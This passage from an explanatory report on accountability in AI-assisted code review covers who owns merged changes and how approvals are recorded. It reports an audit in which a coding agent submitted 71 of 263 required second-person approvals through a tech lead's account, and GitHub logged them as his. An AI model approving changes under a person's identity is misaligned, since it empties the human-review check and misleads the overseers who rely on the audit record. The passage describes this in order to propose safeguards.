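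A colleague who approves a pull request takes on some responsibility for it. An AI reviewer can't be held responsible, so someone else has to take on that share. The Claude Code team's principle, which Wang and colleagues use as a heading, is "You land it, you own it". The pull request's author watches the release with the on-call engineer. Meta requires human authors to belong to an on-call rota, which has a similar effect because the people who use RADAR also have to respond when something breaks.

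Holding authors responsible for their code gives them a good reason to check it. This is harder to justify if Claude wrote the code, another copy of Claude reviewed it, and the author had little time to read it because of the company's targets. When an agent's change merges with no person involved, there is no author to hold responsible. The last people to make a decision were those who wrote the policy or approved the agent's instructions, so a team should record who they are.

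Even an approval recorded under a person's name may not mean that the person reviewed the change. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises an audit by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the financial startup Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that required a second person's approval, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through his account. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as Manji's. He had kept no note of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had left to the agent, so he couldn't tell them apart afterwards.

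GitHub prevents its own Copilot agent from doing this, but not other companies' agents that use a person's login. The remedy is to give each agent its own account and no access to the settings that protect the code. According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's.
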